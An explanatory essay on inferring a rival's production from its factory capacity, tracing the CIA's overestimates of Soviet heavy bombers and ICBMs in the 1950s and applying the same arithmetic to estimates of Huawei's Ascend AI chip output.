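# Inferring a rival's output from its production capacity: Soviet bombers and missiles, Chinese AI chips

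## What does it mean to infer output from capacity?

Inferring output from capacity is a way of estimating how many aircraft, missiles or computer chips a rival produces when outsiders cannot count them. The analyst works out the most that the rival's factories could produce, then subtracts for idle machinery, other products and defective units. Factories are useful evidence because they change slowly and are harder to hide than bombers or chips. A plant has a measurable floor area, a workforce, and machines bought from suppliers, some of which publish their sales figures. For example, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, points out that Besi, which makes machines for bonding pieces of silicon together, reports its revenue from China every quarter.

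In the 1950s the rival was the Soviet Union. The CIA's history *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* describes a country where the police made spying very difficult and where the bases, the weapons and the industry behind them were almost invisible except on staged occasions such as the May Day parade. US intelligence agencies still had to tell the president how many bombers could reach American cities, which they did in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), their agreed written judgments. After a Moscow air display in 1955, the agencies overstated Soviet production of heavy bombers for more than two years. They soon faced the same problem with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs).

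Chinese AI chips are today's counterpart to Soviet bombers and missiles. Huawei designs the Ascend, China's leading AI processor, and relies mainly on the chipmaker SMIC to manufacture it. The US government restricts China's access to both advanced chips and the equipment for making them, so the number of Ascends directly affects how much computing power China can get. Huawei publishes few figures. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that a Huawei chairman announced more than 1,000 shipments of large linked systems but gave no breakdown. Analysts therefore start with the number of silicon discs, or wafers, that SMIC can process in a month. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output at 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026.

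### The calculation

Both cases use the same arithmetic:

output = capacity × time × utilisation × allocation × yield

The table defines each factor and carries two examples through to a result. All the numbers in it are invented.

| Factor | Meaning | Bomber plant | Chip plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The most a plant could produce in a given time if fully staffed, supplied and devoted to one product | 10 bombers a month | 10,000 wafers a month with room for 80 dies (single chips of silicon) on each: 800,000 dies |
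| Time | The months of production that count | 12 | 12 |
| Utilisation | The fraction of capacity that is actually running | 80% | 90% |
| Allocation | The share of running capacity given to one product | 50%, the rest going to airliners | 25%, the rest going to phone chips |
| Yield | The fraction of units that work | 95% | 50% |
| Result | | About 46 bombers | 1.08 million good dies, or 540,000 processors with two dies each |

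Allocation is often the hardest factor to see from outside, because a plant looks much the same whatever it is making. SMIC's advanced wafers go to Huawei's Ascends, to smartphone chips and to the AI chips of Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer. Tom's Hardware notes that SMIC can give Cambricon more only by rebalancing its other commitments. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues judged in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (September 2025) that Ascends got a fairly low share of the wafers because small phone chips made better business sense.

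Yield hardly matters for aircraft, because a factory can usually repair a faulty unit. In chipmaking it can affect output more than any other factor, and it depends on the product as much as on the plant. Defects are spread roughly evenly across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. In an example from Epoch AI, a defect density that leaves 70% of the dies good for a phone chip of 137 square millimetres leaves only 12% good at 800 square millimetres. At those rates, an analyst who applied SMIC's phone-chip yield to a large AI chip would estimate almost six times the true number of good chips.

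The product of the five factors is what the plant could turn out if everything else arrived on time. If the engine works delivers 100 engines a year, the air force gets 25 four-engine bombers, whether the airframe plant could build 46 or 460. The calculation therefore needs a second step, which is to divide the supply of each outside input by the amount that one unit of output takes. The smallest result caps the total, and the input that sets this cap is the binding constraint.

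For AI chips, the usual candidate for the input that limits output is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor dies. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei's output in 2026 would exceed 5 million Ascend 910C chips if there were enough HBM for every advanced die. With only Chinese-made HBM, they expected about 300,000. The difference is seventeenfold, so it hardly matters whether SMIC's yield is 40% or 50%.

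Such a cap holds only for a given design, though. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes just 240,000 Ascends with Chinese HBM, close to what Patel and colleagues expected. But it also includes 750,000 of a newer model that Huawei appears to have designed around slower, more plentiful memory, and about half a million Ascends that use stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

Analysts differ on what limits China's output of AI chips. Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues say it is memory, while Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, stress the shortage of manufacturing capacity at SMIC. A new SMIC production line would add its full output to this year's supply of finished chips if wafers are the constraint, but nothing if memory is.

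### How errors multiply

Because the factors multiply, their errors do too. A 25% overestimate of any one factor would not look careless, but an analyst who makes that error in all five gets 1.25⁵, or 3.05, times the true figure. The 46 bombers in the table would become 139.

Errors that point in different directions partly cancel. If each of the five factors is typically off by 25% in either direction and the errors are independent, the typical error in the result is a factor of about 1.65 rather than 3. But the errors often share a cause. An analyst who believes that the rival has launched a crash programme will raise the guesses for utilisation (night shifts), allocation (other products make way) and probably capacity (new halls going up). If that belief is wrong, all three guesses will be too high.

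The same increase in a factor also matters more when the factor starts low. Raising an assumed yield from 80% to 90% adds an eighth to output, while raising it from 20% to 30% adds half, so small disagreements about yield change estimates much more for an immature process. Even capacity, supposedly the solid factor, can be disputed. TrendForce (2026) relays a report that China's whole advanced output was under 20,000 wafers, while Patel and colleagues had put SMIC's advanced capacity alone at 45,000 a month by the end of 2025.

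Even the number of months a plant has been producing chips is easy to get wrong. Epoch AI assumes five months from starting a wafer to finishing the chip. A new plant that starts its first wafers in January would therefore ship its first chips in June, and an analyst who credits it with twelve months of output that year would overestimate its output by about 70%.

### The learning curve

Capacity changes as workers gain practice. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed a rule for this, now known as Wright's law. As Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer state it, the cost of making a given model of aeroplane at a given plant falls as a power function of the number built so far. Each doubling of the total therefore cuts the cost by the same percentage.

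The CIA used such curves on Soviet aircraft. CIA's *Ruble-Dollar Ratio for Soviet Aircraft* (1960) explains them with an 80% curve, on which every doubling brings the cost of a unit down to 80% of what it was:

| Unit | Cost |
|---|---|
| 1st | $100,000 |
| 2nd | $80,000 |
| 4th | $64,000 |
| 8th | $51,200 |
| 100th | about $22,700 |

In the table, the cost of unit *n* is the cost of the first unit × *n*^(−0.32). The exponent comes from the 80%, since 2^(−0.32) is 0.8. It is close to minus one third, which is why RAND's *An Airframe Production Function* treats "the Minus One-third Curve" and "the Eighty Per Cent Curve" as names for the same curve.

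The curve can also be drawn in hours of labour instead of dollars, and analysts can then use it to forecast output. If a workforce needs a year to build its first ten aircraft, on an 80% curve the same people working the same hours will build about sixteen in the second year. An analyst who assumes that capacity stays at ten a year will underestimate output.

Analysts studying a closed country tend to take the slope from their own country's industry. For the MiG-15 fighter, the CIA asked a US manufacturer what the airframe would have cost to build in his own plant, and got a curve of about 87%. The hundredth aircraft would cost 23% as much as the first on an 80% curve, but 40% as much on an 87% curve.

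Wright's own hypothesis concerned the average labour cost of all units so far, according to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a US Air Force thesis of the 1960s. On that reading, if the first aircraft costs $100,000, an 80% curve makes the second cost $60,000, because the two must average $80,000. Not every part of an aircraft follows a curve. The CIA found that US manufacturers charged the same for the first jet engine as for later ones. In chipmaking, the nearest equivalent to such a curve is the rise in yield as a plant gains experience with a process.

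### Limited by means or by choice

Everything so far assumes that the rival wants as many units as it can get. If it does, a careful count of its factories and scarce inputs should give a forecast close to actual output. But a rival may choose to build fewer units than it could. The count may then be accurate and the forecast still far too high, because output also depends on how much of that capacity the leadership wants to use, and for what.

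Huawei's output in 2026 looks limited by its means. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) describes demand that exceeds what Huawei can supply. In September, sources told Reuters that the indicated price of the forthcoming Ascend 950DT had risen by 20% to 50% in two months, as the cost of HBM rose sharply. Huawei's Eric Xu has said that the company cannot fully meet demand at home and is holding back sales abroad, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (2026), a Ukrainian trade report that draws on Reuters. Xu's remark is the weakest of the three pieces of evidence, because a seller has reasons to advertise that its product is scarce. The price increases are better evidence, because they point to a shortage of a particular input, HBM.

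The Soviet bomber force was limited largely by choice. The CIA history concludes that the Soviets were never as interested in heavy bombers as the West assumed, and that by the late 1950s they had decided to concentrate on ICBMs. They built fewer than 100 of the M-4 Bison, the jet bomber that had caused the alarm. Technical ability also influenced the choice, since they apparently never considered the Bison a satisfactory aircraft. But a more accurate estimate of factory floor space would not have revealed the decision.

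The US analysts knew that they were guessing about what Soviet leaders would do, though their forecast number alone did not show this. The foreword to NIE 11-56, of March 1956, bases the forecast for 1959 on three judgments: that the leaders would regard it as mandatory to strengthen their ability to attack US nuclear forces, that they would have to rely more on aircraft than on missiles throughout the period, and that they would therefore put a substantial effort into long-range bombers. It lists a shift of effort to missiles among the developments that could upset the estimate. It says that the Soviet Union "could acquire" the forecast force and was likely to, but does not say with confidence that it would.

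### Ceiling and floor

Even for a rival that builds as much as it can, capacity is a ceiling on output only if the analyst has counted all of it. Patel and colleagues found that, for its early Ascend chips, Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, in violation of US export controls. Each 910C uses two dies, so that stock was enough for about 1.4 million processors without any SMIC wafers. Patel and colleagues also believe that Huawei is building its own chip plants. An analyst who correctly calculated output from SMIC's capacity and called the result China's maximum would have missed both the TSMC dies and Huawei's plants.

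The US government has kept trying to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule of November 2026 that, among other things, narrows the ways chipmakers can clear advanced chips for designers without US approval. If such rules work, the hidden supply will shrink, and a ceiling based on the capacity of Chinese plants will be more reliable.

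A rival has built at least as many units as outsiders have seen, so observed output sets a floor. That floor can be very low when the rival controls what outsiders see, and it holds only if observers don't count the same unit twice, which is roughly the mistake they made at the 1955 air display. Public statements can also provide a rough floor. If each of Huawei's thousand linked systems were a CloudMatrix 384, which has 384 processors, together they would contain at least 384,000 Ascends. Huawei has not said how many processors each system holds, so this floor also rests on an assumption.

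## How did a few sightings and one factory become a forecast of 800 bombers?

US forecasts of Soviet heavy bombers also started from a minimum count, the number that observers had seen in the air. On 26 April 1956, they saw 34 at once. About three months later, in NIE 11-4-56, US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 800 heavy bombers in service by mid-1960.

The forecast covered two aircraft. The M-4 Bison had four jet engines and was roughly comparable to the American B-52. The Tu-95 Bear had turboprops, which are jet engines that drive propellers. It flew lower and slower than the Bison, but farther.

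### What observers saw

Western observers first saw the Bison, a Soviet jet heavy bomber, at the May Day parade in Moscow in 1954. The Soviet long-range force still flew the Tu-4, a copy of the American B-29 of the Second World War. According to the CIA history, US analysts had thought that a large propeller-driven bomber like the American B-36 would probably come next, and that mass production of jet heavy bombers would follow by the end of the decade. NIE 11-5-54 projected about 100 of these jets by mid-1959.

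An air display in Moscow in 1955 upset this timetable. Ten Bisons apparently flew past the reviewing stand more than once, in different formations, and observers took them for at least 20. Because some of an air force's aircraft are always under repair, observers inferred that the Soviets might have up to 40. That allowance for repairs is reasonable on an ordinary day, but an air force may ready every aircraft it can for a parade. The ten Bisons were probably all that the Soviets had built.

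The CIA history gives conflicting dates for the flight of the ten Bisons, placing it on Aviation Day in one passage and at the May Day air display in another. It then describes the July show at Tushino airfield, where the Bear first appeared, as a separate shock. But an NIE of 17 May 1955, CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Soviet Courses of Action Through 1960* (1955), already listed jet heavy bombers among the aircraft due to enter service that year, along with four-engine turboprops that were "probably heavy bombers". So the July show can't have been the analysts' first news of a turboprop bomber.

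It is also uncertain how much the Soviets deceived anyone. The CIA history reports that people later blamed the crisis on a deliberate trick at the 1955 display. But CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception*, a special estimate of May 1957, judged it unlikely that trickery had inflated the agencies' count of Soviet bombers as of July 1956. The Soviets had neglected easy ways to push the count higher, and had let the agencies see evidence that led them to lower it. This doesn't rule out a trick in 1955, but it is evidence against a sustained campaign of deception.

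The count of Soviet bombers stayed too high into the spring of 1956. The agencies estimated in NIE 11-56 that Soviet units had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears on 1 January 1956. In April, the Director of Central Intelligence prepared a presentation for a Senate committee, CIA's *Communist Bloc Air Capabilities Through Mid-1959* (1956), which put the number in operation at about 90. In July, production analysts concluded in CIA's *Quarterly Estimate of the Production of Aircraft in the Sino-Soviet Bloc* (1956) that Soviet factories had built at most 27 Bisons and about six Bears by the end of 1955. If they were right, the January figure of 75 was more than twice the number that existed.

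The sightings mattered more for what they suggested about Soviet intentions than for their effect on the count. If the Soviet Union had so many jet bombers by 1955, it had to be running a crash programme, which could be expected to go on to build hundreds. The excess of about 40 aircraft can't explain a forecast of 800, and the agencies themselves wrote in May 1957 that an error in the current count would have only a slight effect on their figure for 1960.

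### How the CIA estimated aircraft production

To turn a programme into numbers, analysts needed some idea of how fast a Soviet plant could work. CIA's *Computation of Input Requirements of the Aircraft Industry of the USSR* (1952) sets out arithmetic that the agency was then developing, partly from wartime work by T. P. Wright, the engineer behind Wright's law. The sum starts from a given output and ends with the workforce it would take:

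direct workers = aircraft per month × airframe weight × labour hours per pound ÷ effective hours per worker per month

The CIA assumed that direct workers, the people who build the aircraft, each worked 182 hours a month and that 70% of those hours were effective, which leaves 127.4. It also assumed that direct workers made up half the staff of a plant at full capacity. The Tu-4's airframe weighed 35,100 pounds, and the thousandth one took an estimated 1.39 hours per pound to build. A plant therefore needed 383 direct workers, or 766 employees, to build one a month.

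An analyst who knows the size of the workforce can estimate output from it, but can easily go wrong by ignoring how many aircraft the plant has already built or how much of its capacity is in use. Labour hours per aircraft fall along an 80% learning curve, so the tenth aircraft takes about 4.6 times as many hours as the thousandth. Office staff and other overhead workers also stay on the payroll however little the plant produces. The CIA calculated that a plant running at a fifth of capacity needs 1,721 employees for each Tu-4 it builds a month, instead of 766. A workforce of 17,000 could therefore be building 22 Tu-4s a month in a busy plant, or ten in a larger one that was mostly idle.

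The CIA took many of its constants from US experience, and its analysts wrote that the work on them left "much to be desired".

The same report describes a model plant with a million square feet of floor space. The analysts assumed that it could produce 700,000 pounds of airframe a month on three shifts. They used the model to estimate energy consumption and assumed that a Soviet plant would be as efficient overall as an American one.

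By 1956 the CIA's production analysts were also relying on an "acceleration curve" based on the experience of US aircraft plants since the war. Once they decided that a model was in series production, they could use such a curve to project a rising monthly output, whether or not anyone had seen the aircraft.

The estimate of Bison production soon exceeded the plant's actual output. In the quarterly estimate of July 1956, the analysts credited the Soviets with 13 Bisons in the first quarter of the year and 16 in the second. Evidence that arrived too late to include except in footnotes suggested that the true total for the half-year was below ten. The analysts called this possible in one footnote and probable in another.

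The analysts had already cut their Bison total for the end of 1955 to 27. They cited as strong support that observers at the factory in Moscow had seen few of the bombers.

### The factory at Fili

The Bison plant was Airframe Plant No. 23 at Fili, less than four nautical miles west of the Kremlin. The CIA's study of the plant's size, *Estimated Floorspace of Moscow/Fili Airframe Plant No. 23*, is dated October 1957, more than a year after the forecast of 800, so it can't have been the basis for that forecast. But it shows how little information the analysts had, even then.

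The analysts first measured the buildings in German aerial photographs from September 1942, which gave a roof area of about 2.1 million square feet. Roof area leaves out upper storeys, so they added about 280,000 square feet for these, based on ground photographs and the accounts of returned German prisoners of war. They added another 420,000 for three large buildings finished since the war, which observers had photographed from the ground. The total floor area of about 2.8 million square feet made Fili one of the five largest airframe plants in the Soviet Union.

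Working out what went on inside the plant was harder. The prisoners had been inside, but much had changed since they left. Where the analysts did not know a building's function, they guessed. They connected two of the new buildings with the Bison mainly because the construction and the first Bison production were reported at nearly the same time. They placed final assembly in a hall of about 190,000 square feet, or 7% of the plant's floor space, but knew nothing of its layout.

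A rough calculation, not the CIA's, shows how large the error could be. The 1952 model plant, scaled up to Fili's 2.8 million square feet, would produce 1.96 million pounds of airframe a month. The CIA's production tables imply that a Bison took about 112,000 pounds, including spare parts, so the ceiling would be 17 or 18 Bisons a month. A later CIA estimate put Fili's average in 1960 at slightly fewer than two. An analyst who measured the floor area perfectly but assumed that the whole plant was building Bisons on three shifts would have overestimated output about ninefold.

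### From a bomber force to a production rate

In NIE 11-56, issued in March 1956 as CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956), the forecast starts from the Soviet air force rather than from its factories. The agencies had no evidence that the Soviets meant to cut the number of their long-range units. They therefore carried the existing force forward and filled it with new aircraft as the old ones retired:

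| Bomber | In service, 1 January 1956 | Forecast for mid-1959 |
|---|---|---|
| Tu-4 Bull (piston engines, medium) | 760 | 0 |
| Tu-16 Badger (jet, medium) | 310 | 700 |
| Bison (jet, heavy) | 40 | 400 |
| Bear (turboprop, heavy) | 35 | 300 |
| Total | 1,145 | 1,400 |

This forecasting method implies a large demand for new bombers. Once the Soviets retire their 760 Tu-4s, they have to replace them unless they are content with a smaller force.

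The agencies based their forecast on what they thought the Soviets required and what they thought the factories could produce. They expected about 700 Bisons and 460 Bears to be built by mid-1959, many more than they forecast for operational units. To reach those totals from the 75 heavy bombers supposedly in service in January 1956, the factories would have had to build 26 a month for three and a half years, including about 16 Bisons a month, close to the illustrative ceiling for the whole Fili factory.

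NIE 11-4-56, issued on 2 August 1956, forecast that the Soviets would have about 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960. At the time, the agencies thought the Soviets had built about 40 Bisons and about 40 Bears. They projected 90 Bisons and 130 Bears in service by mid-1957, which meant adding nearly 12 aircraft a month. Reaching 800 three years later would have meant adding about 16 a month. Production would have had to exceed both rates, because some aircraft crash or go to other uses.

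The agencies thought the Soviet Union could acquire more than 800 bombers. CIA (1957), a special estimate from January, divides the 800 into 500 Bisons and 300 Bears. It excludes the larger force the Soviets could acquire if they chose an attack date well in advance and built up for it.

They were probably right that Soviet industry could have built 800 heavy bombers. Going from 40 of each type to 500 Bisons and 300 Bears in four years would take about 19 million pounds of airframe a year. By the CIA's figures, Soviet plants had put 18 million pounds into medium and heavy bombers in 1955, mostly into the Badger. The Soviets could therefore have reached 800 without greatly expanding the industry, but only if they wanted heavy bombers much more than they had so far.

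### The argument behind the number

The agencies admitted that they had very little evidence on this point. In NIE 11-56 they wrote that they lacked the intelligence to estimate the planned size of the Soviet long-range force "with a confidence that satisfies us". They had what they called tenuous evidence that Bears had reached operational units, and no sign that Soviet in-flight refuelling had gone beyond experiments, though the Soviets would probably need it to send much of the force to the United States and back.

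They also noted that the Soviets would probably need more airfields and longer runways at home to base the forecast number of heavy bombers. Construction was therefore another sign to watch for, besides the aircraft themselves. They did see signs of runway work, both at home bases and in the Arctic, but longer runways are useful to medium bombers too.

The May 1957 special estimate on deception states the argument for 800 most plainly. The agencies considered the possibility that the Soviets had no military need for a large heavy bomber force in 1960 and were keeping a leisurely programme going only to make Americans think they did. The agencies had no conclusive evidence against this, but they rejected it on general principles. They reasoned, much as in NIE 11-56, that the Soviets needed to be able to strike other continents and would have to rely mainly on bombers for some years, so they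 would build them.

A government that needs a weapon will not necessarily build it. It can decide to go without for a few years, especially if the weapon on offer is poor and a better one is on the way. To infer production from need, the agencies had to assume that Soviet leaders would find a temporary weakness intolerable, as American leaders might have. They conceded that their forecast rested more on "deduction and argument" than on tangible evidence, and that they might have deceived themselves. The Army's intelligence chief had refused to endorse the forecast of heavy bomber strength.

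### What the U-2 photographed

Between 20 June and 10 July 1956 the U-2, the CIA's new high-altitude spy plane, made eight flights beyond the Iron Curtain, five of them over the Soviet Union. The US Air Force had claimed that the Soviets had almost 100 Bisons. CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* reports that photo interpreters found none at the nine long-range bomber bases the U-2 had photographed.

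The photographs made it very hard to believe that about 100 Bisons were already spread through the operational units, but they did not show how many there were. NIE 11-56 had listed about 25 home bases for Soviet long-range bombers, so most bases were probably not in the pictures. Some Bisons certainly existed, since observers had seen 22 in the air in April.

The forecast outlasted the flights, which the CIA account treats as the end of the controversy. The agencies repeated the figures of 500 Bisons and 300 Bears in January 1957, half a year after the flights, and in May they still had no new figures. A photograph of an empty base in 1956 could not show how many bombers the Soviets would have in later years, and it did not affect the argument from Soviet needs.

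Secrecy made things worse because many analysts who could have used the U-2 photographs never saw them. The CIA cleared only people in certain posts to see the pictures, and its security office kept the information out of CIA publications.

When the CIA began to give lower figures for Bison production in November 1956, some members of Congress suspected that either someone had inflated the old figures to win money for the Air Force or the White House had ordered lower ones to save money. Nobody could answer them by naming the main source of the new figures, the U-2, because Congress did not know it existed.

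### The effect on the B-52

By then the bomber estimates had affected American plans. In its quarterly estimate of July 1956, the CIA credited Soviet factories with building 67 heavy bombers in the first half of the year, while the US Air Force accepted 16. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, warned that within a few years the Soviets would have twice as many Bisons as the United States had B-52s. *U.S. Air Force Budget* (1956), in the New Zealand newspaper Press, reported his warning and a reply from Defense Secretary Charles Wilson, who argued that the B-52 was far superior in altitude and range. The Soviets also had no tankers to refuel the Bison in flight, so on a round trip it could reach only a limited number of American targets.

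Even so, according to Time's *Defense Airplane Slowdown*, Wilson had raised the B-52 production goal from 17 a month to 20, at a time when actual output was about six. The following year he cut the goal to 15 and said that US intelligence had overrated Soviet production. He also cut it because an improved B-52 was in testing, and slower production would leave the Air Force with fewer of the old model.

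In the CIA's account, the U-2 photographs allowed the White House to refuse Air Force requests for more B-52s. So they probably saved money, but it is hard to say how much, because actual production was never close to the goal of 20 and the improved model would have been a reason to slow down anyway.

### How the forecast came down

On 16 May 1957 Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA office that drafted the NIEs, sent a colleague a memorandum titled *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength*. Kent's staff believed that Soviet units probably had 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears. The projection for mid-1957, only weeks away, was 90 Bisons and 130 Bears.

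The Soviet programme had "again lagged" behind the estimate, and Kent agreed that this cast doubt on the forecast of 800 bombers. The Soviets had about 75 heavy bombers and would now have had to add about 20 a month for three years to reach 800. Each year of slow production made the forecast less believable, because it left the Soviets less time to reach the same total.

Kent nevertheless advised against an immediate correction, so the official number stayed in place after the people responsible for it had begun to doubt it. He thought the agencies could probably agree on a new figure for the present, something under 50 Bisons and 50 Bears, but the important question was the future make-up of the whole bomber force. Better evidence on production seemed likely within months, and some inconclusive evidence suggested that Bison production at Fili was rising at last. Kent also doubted that it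 was wise to publish a corrected bomber forecast separately from those for submarines and missiles.

The reduction came in two steps. In *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, John Eisenhower, the president's son and a White House aide, set the estimates of 1957 and 1958 side by side. Both cover heavy bombers and the tankers that would refuel them:

| Year | NIE 11-4-57 | NIE 11-4-58 |
|---|---|---|
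| 1957 | 90–150 | |
| 1958 | 150–250 | 100–125 |
| 1959 | 250–450 | 100–150 |
| 1960 | 400–600 | 100–200 |
| 1961 | 400–600 | 150–250 |
| 1962 | 400–600 | 200–300 |
| 1963 | | 200–300 |

The forecast for 1960 fell from 800 to a range centred on 500, and then to one centred on 150. The Army and the Joint Staff thought the 1957 figures were too high, the Navy favoured the lower end of the range, and the Air Force said the figures counted only bombers and that any tankers should be added.

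In 1957 the agencies expected a steep rise to begin within a year or so. In 1958 they still expected a rise, but a gentler one after 1960. According to the CIA history, the Bear force stayed at about 100 throughout the Cold War. The Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons.

NIE 11-5-54 forecast that the Soviets would have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959, which proved much more accurate than later forecasts. The analysts had less information than their successors and may simply have been lucky. But the extra information from 1955 and 1956 was mostly about aircraft and factories. It showed that the Soviets could build heavy bombers, and analysts took it as evidence that they would build a great many.

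### Where the capacity went

Much of the Soviet capacity for large aircraft went into the Badger, a medium bomber. By the CIA's count, the Soviets had built 640 of them by July 1956, including 300 in 1955. A Badger's airframe weighed about 50,000 pounds, so the airframes built in 1955 weighed as much as those of 130 Bison heavy bombers. Converting the plants would have taken time, but over four years the Soviets could have moved a good deal of labour and floor space to heavy bombers.

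In NIE 11-56 the agencies had expected 700 Badgers in service by mid-1959. With 640 already built, analysts could reasonably have expected production to slow soon and free some capacity for larger aircraft. But Kent wrote in May 1957 that Badger production was continuing at a high rate and that there might soon be considerably more than 700. The analysts had a fairly good idea of the Soviet industry's total capacity to build bombers, but they misjudged how the Soviets would divide it between Badgers and larger bombers.

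The Badger also fitted Soviet habits better. According to the CIA history, the Soviet air force had shown little interest in heavy bombers before the Second World War, and during the war it had concentrated on fighters and light and medium bombers. Afterwards it seemed to care more about targets in Europe and Asia than about North America. A Badger could hit those targets and return, but it could reach most of the important targets in the United States only on a one-way mission with refuelling in flight.

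Soviet leaders wanted a way to strike the United States, and by the late 1950s they had chosen the ICBM. In NIE 11-4-58, US intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviets had probably decided within the past year or so against rapidly building up their Bison and Bear bombers.

As early as May 1957, when their official forecast was still 800 bombers, the agencies had imagined a Soviet Union that kept building bombers while putting its real effort into missiles. Their special estimate on deception discussed how analysts can mislead themselves, and gave the hypothetical example of a Soviet heavy bomber programme that now served mainly to hide progress in guided missiles. Nothing suggests that the Bison was a decoy.

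## How were Soviet missiles forecast before any production had been seen?

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM, and by early November it had put two satellites into orbit. US intelligence agencies could detect launches from the Soviet test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, but they knew of no factory producing the missile in quantity and no base deploying it. With the Bison bomber, they had at least had sightings of the aircraft and known of the plant at Fili. A flight test can show that a missile works, but it gives little idea of how many a government will buy.

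The agencies' forecasts over the next four years led to the "missile gap", the belief that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird describe the gap as a comparison between the planned US force and mistaken estimates of the future Soviet one. In February 1960 the agencies forecast that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, but the actual number was four.

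### A programme for 500 missiles

CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), the agencies' special estimate of that December, is based on four launches from Tyuratam: two probable missile tests and two satellite launches. The Joint Staff's intelligence deputy thought the two probable missile tests had instead been trials of satellite rockets, and that ICBM flight tests had not yet begun.

The agencies wrote that they did not know which factories were working on the missile and had no direct evidence of preparations to produce it in quantity. But they knew that Soviet industry had the necessary skills and believed that Soviet leaders badly wanted ICBMs, so they inferred that the leaders would provide whatever resources the programme needed.

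To forecast dates, the agencies defined two milestones. A "first" capability meant ten prototype missiles with trained units at finished launch sites, and a "substantial" capability meant 500 missiles. The agencies called both definitions arbitrary. They then asked how soon the Soviets could reach 500.

The Soviets would have to build more than 700 missiles to have 500 at launch sites, because tests, training and reserves would use up the rest. The agencies assumed that production would rise from six or seven missiles a month to 40 over 10 to 14 months. If it rose steadily over twelve months, the factories would build about 280 missiles in that year and need another ten or eleven months at the full rate to reach 700, for a total of just under two years. The agencies concluded that the Soviets could have 500 missiles in place two or at most three years after the first ten, which they expected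 between mid-1958 and mid-1959.

They also estimated that simple launch sites above ground would cost about $2.2 billion, a system of 50 missile trains $2.5 billion, and sites hardened against nuclear attack $3.5 billion. They judged that the Soviet economy could afford any of these.

This is a calculation of what a large industrial country could do if it tried. The agencies acknowledged that they had no evidence that the Soviets were planning this programme.

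The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (NIE 11-5-58) repeated the exercise in 1958. It now forecast the first ten missiles for 1959, and estimated that the Soviets could have 100 about a year later and 500 in 1961, or 1962 at the latest. According to a footnote, the figures of 100 and 500 were chosen arbitrarily to measure Soviet capacity and were not an estimate of "probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles".

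### Fewer tests than expected

In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. Parkinson and Potter write in *Closing the Missile Gap* that a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact.

Flight tests suggested a slower programme. A panel of missile experts, led by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft, had counted ten Soviet ICBM tests by November 1958 and expected another 20 to 30 by the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959, the Soviets had carried out only 15 more. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace and that the Soviets would deploy no more than 400 to 500 missiles, possibly by late 1962.

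The slow testing was good evidence against a crash programme, and the agencies soon adopted the panel's view of the pace. But they could not infer from the testing how large a deliberate programme would be. The same missile was also used to launch spacecraft, so continued launches did not necessarily mean that the Soviets intended to deploy it as a weapon.

### How many missiles would the Soviets want?

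In CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (NIE 11-8-59, February 1960), US intelligence agencies tried to forecast the missile force the Soviets would actually build. They thought this depended above all on what Soviet leaders wanted the missiles to do, so they calculated how many ICBMs it would take to destroy the bases from which the United States could strike back.

The calculation begins with a single target. If each missile has the same independent chance *p* of destroying it, then *n* missiles leave it standing with a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be sure of destroying it with a probability *A*, the attacker needs

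*n* = ln(1 − *A*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

The agencies worked out how many missiles each type of target would need, multiplied that by the number of such targets and added the results. They then allowed for missiles under repair, in tests or in training.

The number of missiles needed depends heavily on how sure the attacker wants to be. The agencies reported that accepting 70% assurance instead of 90% would halve the number, and accepting 50% would cut it to a third. The formula gives almost the same reductions whatever the value of *p*. The agencies did not know what level of assurance Soviet planners would demand.

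They were also unsure how good the missile was. For 1961 their "best" version landed within 2.2 nautical miles of its target half the time and worked in flight 80% of the time. For the "worst" version the figures were 3.7 miles and 62%. The number of missiles the Soviets would need on launchers in mid-1961 therefore varied widely:

| Targets, with at least 90% assurance | "Best" missile | "Worst" missile |
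|---|---|---|
| Bomber bases, unprotected missile sites and command posts | 225 | 470 |
| The same, plus protected missile sites and naval bases | 480 | 1,340 |

The agencies ruled out a goal of 480 or more because it would have required a crash programme, and they saw no sign of one. They concluded that the Soviets wanted enough missiles for "a substantial deterrent and pre-emptive attack capability", a goal that did not specify a number. A pre-emptive attack is one that a country launches when it believes its enemy is about to strike.

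### One factory or two

Forecasters based their missile estimate on hypothetical factories. As an example, they assumed that one large assembly plant, already operating, would build up to 15 missiles a month, while construction teams built up to nine launchers a month. They then added a second plant, whose missiles would reach units six to nine months after the first plant's. Soviet factories had started work on the Badger bomber at similar intervals, with the second plant beginning ten months after the first and the third seven months after the second.

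| | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plant: missiles built | 60 | 230 | 410 | 560 |
| One plant: missiles on launchers | 35 | 140 | 250 | 350 |
| Two plants: missiles built | 60 | 350 | 550 | 700 |
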